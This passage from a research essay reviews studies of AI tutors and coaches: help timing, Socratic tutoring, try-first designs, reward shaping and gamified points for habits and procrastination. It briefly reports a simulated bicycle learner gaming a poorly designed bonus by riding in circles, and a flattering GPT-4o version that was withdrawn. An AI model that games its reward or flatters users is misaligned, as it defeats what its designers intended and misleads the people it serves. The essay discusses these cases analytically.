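The models were more selective when they had access to the whole attempt and to whether the answer was right, stepping in 54% of the time and on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. Some of the excess help therefore came from uncertainty about whether the student would recover. This is an argument for having Hanna finish an attempt before the assistant comments, because the assistant would then have more information about what she needs.

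For comparison, 25 people from a paid-study website played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers, also seeing the reasoning piece by piece.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| How often they stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning they saw first | 74% | 24% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that came close to revealing it | 30% | 45% |

Only about 1% of the people's messages, and none of the models', were mainly meant to support persistence or ease frustration.

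The models' interruptions corrected a wrong answer 26% of the time and made a right one wrong 5% of the time, but they did not reliably help the student solve a similar problem afterwards. This is weak evidence about human learners, because the student was a program that could learn only by having the earlier exchange in front of it and could not get bored or discouraged. Most assistants also wait for a question instead of watching someone work. The results show that models tend to help early and fully when left to choose, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

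### Making people wait

If assistants help too early, one remedy is to make people start alone. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested this with 334 students in a Berlin laboratory. The students had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a test in which they were paid for correct answers. Of these, 112 had only the text, 102 could also question an AI tutor throughout, and 120 got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* appears to describe the same experiment, so it should not count as separate evidence.

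On the test, which all students took without the tutor, those who had been free to use it throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that waiting would help. In their abstract, they call the advantage of free access over waiting significant, but the evidence for it is only marginal (*p* = 0.066). The safer conclusion is that the delay showed no benefit.

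Students with free access to the tutor read for nearly six minutes on average before sending their first message, and asked more as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students' questions had piled up, and that it is better to clear up confusion as it arises. However, the students who waited also had the tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25, which may have mattered as much as the timing.

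As in the Middlebury experiment, nobody could finish early, so the results don't show how long students would have chosen to study. The kind of task may also matter. Chess players did better when they saw the best move only after trying to find it, but waiting did not help in Berlin, perhaps because a student who asks about a textbook chapter still has to read it.

The tutor also seemed to help students more if they were better at self-regulation. Those who said they rarely put off learning tasks gained 0.35 standard deviations, while procrastinators gained less, and their gain could have been due to chance. Fischer and colleagues consider such comparisons only suggestive, but the results are a reason to doubt that access to a good tutor is enough for people who struggle to keep working.

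### Trying first, then getting help

A timer can't detect whether someone has made an attempt. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) instead required some students to produce something before they got help. The 97 participants, all taking an online graduate data science course, had to write a hint for someone whose program contained mistakes. Some wrote it alone, some could see a GPT-4 hint on demand, and some wrote their own, then revised it after seeing GPT-4's.

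Students who tried first ended up with hints that scored about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than those of students who worked alone. Hints from students with help on demand scored 0.75 points higher than those of students working alone, a marginally significant difference after correction (*p* = 0.08). Singh and colleagues did not report a significant advantage for trying first over help on demand. Students with access to GPT-4's hints could also borrow from them, so the quality of their final hints does not measure what they could do alone.

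The course ended with a test of data manipulation. Among 55 students with similar starting scores, those who had worked alone and those who had tried before getting help both averaged 5.7 out of 10, while those who had received help on demand averaged 4.8. This would fit the idea that instant help reduced learning and an initial attempt prevented the loss. But the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18), and many students skipped the test because a misprint in the syllabus made it look optional.

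The trial also recorded time, a rough measure of effort. In the first week, a typical student who had to try first spent 28 minutes on the task, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Some of the extra time went on writing the hint twice. In the second week, the figures were 13 and 10 minutes, and the difference was no longer significant. Students may have become quicker, or learned to write something brief to get to the next screen. They received credit for any hint they handed in, so they could meet the requirement to try first without making a serious attempt.

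Working without AI did not guarantee effort either. About 45% of the hints that students wrote alone identified none of the mistakes, and Singh and colleagues suspect that some students wrote hints only for the credit.

### Questions instead of answers

A *Socratic* tutor answers a question with questions that lead the student towards the answer. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) tested whether using one changes how people use AI once nobody is guiding them. The participants were 66 students on a graduate robotics course in Switzerland. For six weeks, half of them, chosen at random, had a Socratic tutor in their programming labs. The others had a tutor that made them improve a vague or lazy request before it would answer. Both tutors used GPT-5.

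In the first of three lab sessions, students with the Socratic tutor completed less of the task than the others, but this difference had disappeared by the second. They learned no more than the others in the first two sessions, but improved by 0.72 standard deviations more in the third.

That figure overstates their advantage, because they began the third session about half a standard deviation behind and finished only 0.2 ahead. Some of the gain may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do closer to average on the next.

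The results from the three-week project after the labs are more relevant to motivation. During the project, 52 of the students used an ordinary version of the chatbot that gave direct answers. Brender and colleagues grouped these students by what they mostly asked it for.

| Main use of the chatbot | Had the Socratic tutor | Had the other tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Getting code written | 14 | 11 |
| Understanding the material | 13 | 4 |
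| Fixing errors | 2 | 8 |

Students who had used the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask for explanations when they could have had answers, a sign of better self-regulation. Project teams with more students who asked for explanations also did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who mainly fixed errors. But every group had a tutor, so the Socratic tutor may have taught students to look for understanding, or the other tutor may have taught them to rely on an AI to write their requests. In the third lab, students using the other tutor copied and pasted 17 of the 35 improved requests it suggested.

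The groups were small, and students volunteered to use the project chatbot. The groups had not differed in what they asked for in the third lab session either. The trial is encouraging because it looked at what people did after the guidance stopped, but a larger trial would need to compare Socratic tutoring with an ordinary assistant from the start.

### Rewards that track progress

Designers can also reward effort, for example with points or badges, but a careless scheme can reward the wrong thing. The same problem occurs in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It got a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start and kept collecting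 the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be a rough estimate of how good it is to be there. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the weight given to the future, as in the theory of mental effort. Suppose γ is 1, and Hanna's application has a potential of 0 at the start, 5 when it is halfway done and 10 when it is finished. She gets halfway, deletes everything, and begins again.

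| Move | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 5 − 0 | +5 |
| Halfway back to start | 0 − 5 | −5 |
| Start to halfway again | 5 − 0 | +5 |
| Halfway to finished | 10 − 5 | +5 |

She ends with 10 points, the same as if she had gone straight through. Slipping back and redoing a step earns her nothing extra, because the bonuses along any route add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. If the companion instead gave her a point for every message, she could finish the application in 20 messages and earn 20 points, or chat all evening and earn 200.

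The rewards and penalties also cancel when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9, getting halfway earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Slipping back loses 5, but this happens one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the loop again adds up to zero. Staying at the halfway point loses 0.5 per step (0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5).

Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses never change which plan is best. The bonuses lower the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep the same ranking. Poorly chosen potentials may slow the program's learning, but they can't make riding in circles the best plan.

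### Points against procrastination

People often put off what they know is the best plan because it takes effort now and the reward comes later. In *Gamification of Behavior Change*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues describe a way to address this by awarding points according to how much each action improves a person's long-term prospects. Someone who cared only about the immediate reward, including the points, would then choose what is best in the long run.

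Lieder's group tested the idea on procrastination in a study published in 2019. About 110 people received a to-do list of five daunting writing assignments with a distant deadline, and would earn a $20 bonus only if they finished all five. For some, the list used points or virtual dollars to show how much closer each assignment would bring them to the bonus. Of these people, 85% finished everything. Among the others, 56% did, and those who saw the same number of points for every assignment did no better than those who saw none.

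The calculated points reduced procrastination, but there is little sign that they increased persistence once people had started. With them, 87% of people completed a first assignment, compared with 60% of the others. Among those who completed one, about 95% finished the rest, whether or not they had calculated points.

In another experiment, about 130 people had ten assignments, five from a project worth $20 and five from one worth $1. With calculated points, 11% of people worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% without points and 42% when points depended only on an assignment's length. Rewarding the quantity of work alone may therefore have drawn some people into work that was hardly worth doing. But people with calculated points were not significantly more likely to finish the $20 project.

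### Where people differ from artificial learners

With γ at 1, the theorem assumes that every route eventually leads to the same final state, but Hanna can quit halfway. If getting that far takes effort equivalent to 4 points and she values her 5 points at face value, she ends up 1 point ahead with a half-finished application that is useless to her. To restore the guarantee, the app would have to leave her with the same total whether she finished or quit, and few people would find that motivating. Giving more points for finishing is probably better, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

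An artificial learner also can't misreport its progress, because the program that gives the reward can read its state directly. An app often has to ask Hanna whether she has finished the page. It also needs an up-to-date record of what she wants. The engineer decides what counts as success for the bicycle program, but Hanna may sensibly decide in March that she would rather work in a clinic than in research. Points for finishing the application would then push her towards a goal she no longer has.

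Points might also reduce intrinsic motivation, as expected payments tended to do in the experiments that Deci, Koestner and Ryan reviewed. The theorem treats the original reward as fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who enjoys writing less once it earns points. Lieder and colleagues cite studies in which points left intrinsic motivation unchanged, but also evidence that points can sometimes undermine it. Points are probably safer for chores than for work that people already like.

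### When the coaching ends

Lieder and colleagues also tested calculated points in a chatbot that helped people build a habit of drinking water. People chose the moment, such as the first bite of lunch, and how much to drink. The chatbot kept an estimate of the strength of the habit, *h*, between 0 and 1, and updated it each day:

after drinking: h + 0.1 × (1 − h)
after missing: h × 0.9

The reward for drinking depended on 1 − *h*, so like scaffolding, it shrank as the habit grew. Someone who had drunk the water on two of the previous seven days started with an *h* of 0.29, and on the first day earned 9 points for drinking or lost 4 for not drinking.

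The main analysis covered 118 people. Over the 21 days of coaching, those who got points reported drinking on an average of 14.7 days. The average was 11.6 days both for people who got only reminders and encouraging messages and for people who got none of these. In the two weeks after the coaching, all three groups reported drinking on about five days a week, up from about two before the study, and the points group no longer had a detectable advantage. Making a specific plan and reporting on it, which everyone did, may have been enough.

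The advantage during the coaching is also uncertain, because it is based on what people told the chatbot. They earned points for saying they had drunk the water, so some may have said so when they hadn't. The advantage disappeared when honest and dishonest answers earned the same points. But the trial was small, and Lieder and colleagues note that it could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

Exercise trials can avoid this problem by using phones and watches to record activity. *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week randomised trial of an app with 54 people. Everyone got weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as they made progress, and half also had an AI coach that helped them make and adjust their plans. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), people with the coach used the app five times as much as the others but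 were about as active on average. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on exercise.

In interviews, people mostly credited the plans, the garden and the reminders with keeping them on track. Those with Beebo said they enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a session. One said that moving a session had kept them from missing it. Another complained that the coach was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce it. A coach might therefore do better to offer another time before it offers a shorter workout.

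There is little good evidence about what people do after a coach is gone. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) cites a review of health chatbots that found small to moderate effects with limited durability. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) notes that GPTCoach, an earlier system on which Beebo builds, supported only a first consultation. In the Swiss trial of AI exercise partners, researchers kept counting steps for three months after the partners were gone, but Silacci and colleagues acknowledge that some students left once they had received part of their payment. Those who remained may have been more motivated. The trial of the career coach Leon followed people's work goals for only two weeks.

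### Who would use a demanding assistant

People may turn off an assistant that makes them work, or switch to another. Students in the robotics course rated the Socratic tutor lower for helping them learn (*d* = 0.5), even though they had learned at least as much with it. Brender and colleagues also cite research in which students resisted and bypassed restrictive interfaces. In the data science course, students who had to try first were less keen to do such exercises again than students in the other groups.

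A mild default may keep more people using an assistant than a strict rule would. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the assistant gave the full answer only on request, and most people never asked for it. Hanna could still get an answer in seconds, so she would have little reason to leave. Some of the dislike may also fade, because the Socratic tutor slowed students down only in the first session.

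Companies may have little reason to build demanding assistants if pleasing ones keep more customers. A developer that judged Beebo by time in the app would call it a great success, although people did not exercise more. But some customers pay for results. A school can compare exam marks before it renews a contract, and an employer can check whether trainees can do the work alone. Developers also sometimes put other considerations ahead of immediate approval, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o that users had liked. The incentive to please is strongest where nobody measures anything except use, which is probably the case for most people who talk to a companion at home.

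Withholding answers from adults can also be paternalistic. A nurse who needs a dose converted doesn't need a Socratic dialogue, and Hanna may want a quick answer on the night her application is due. An assistant often can't tell from a question whether someone wants to learn or just needs the result. Even a well-meant rule can be wrong, as the delay in the Berlin experiment may have been.

Letting people choose their own limits answers much of this objection. Hanna could set the assistant to ask her to attempt every statistics problem until the exam, and to answer everything else directly. The restriction would then serve a goal she had chosen. The water-drinking chatbot worked this way, and Silacci and colleagues suggest that future studies let people set their own activity goals instead of giving everyone a target of 10,000 steps.

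If Hanna can cancel such a commitment with one click, the answer is as tempting at midnight as it was before. If cancelling takes effect the next morning, she has less temptation to resist, which in Fudenberg and Levine's model makes the harder option easier to choose. Hints should stay available in the meantime, or she might give up on a problem she could have solved with one sentence of help.

People can also commit themselves to the wrong thing. Students in the Berlin experiment thought it best to read for about 16 minutes before turning to the tutor, but those who were free to start sooner did so after about six minutes and scored highest. If Hanna set herself a 16-minute wait, she might learn less and blame herself for finding it hard. The assistant could give her a few problems to do alone every two weeks and show her the results, so she could change the rule if it wasn't helping.
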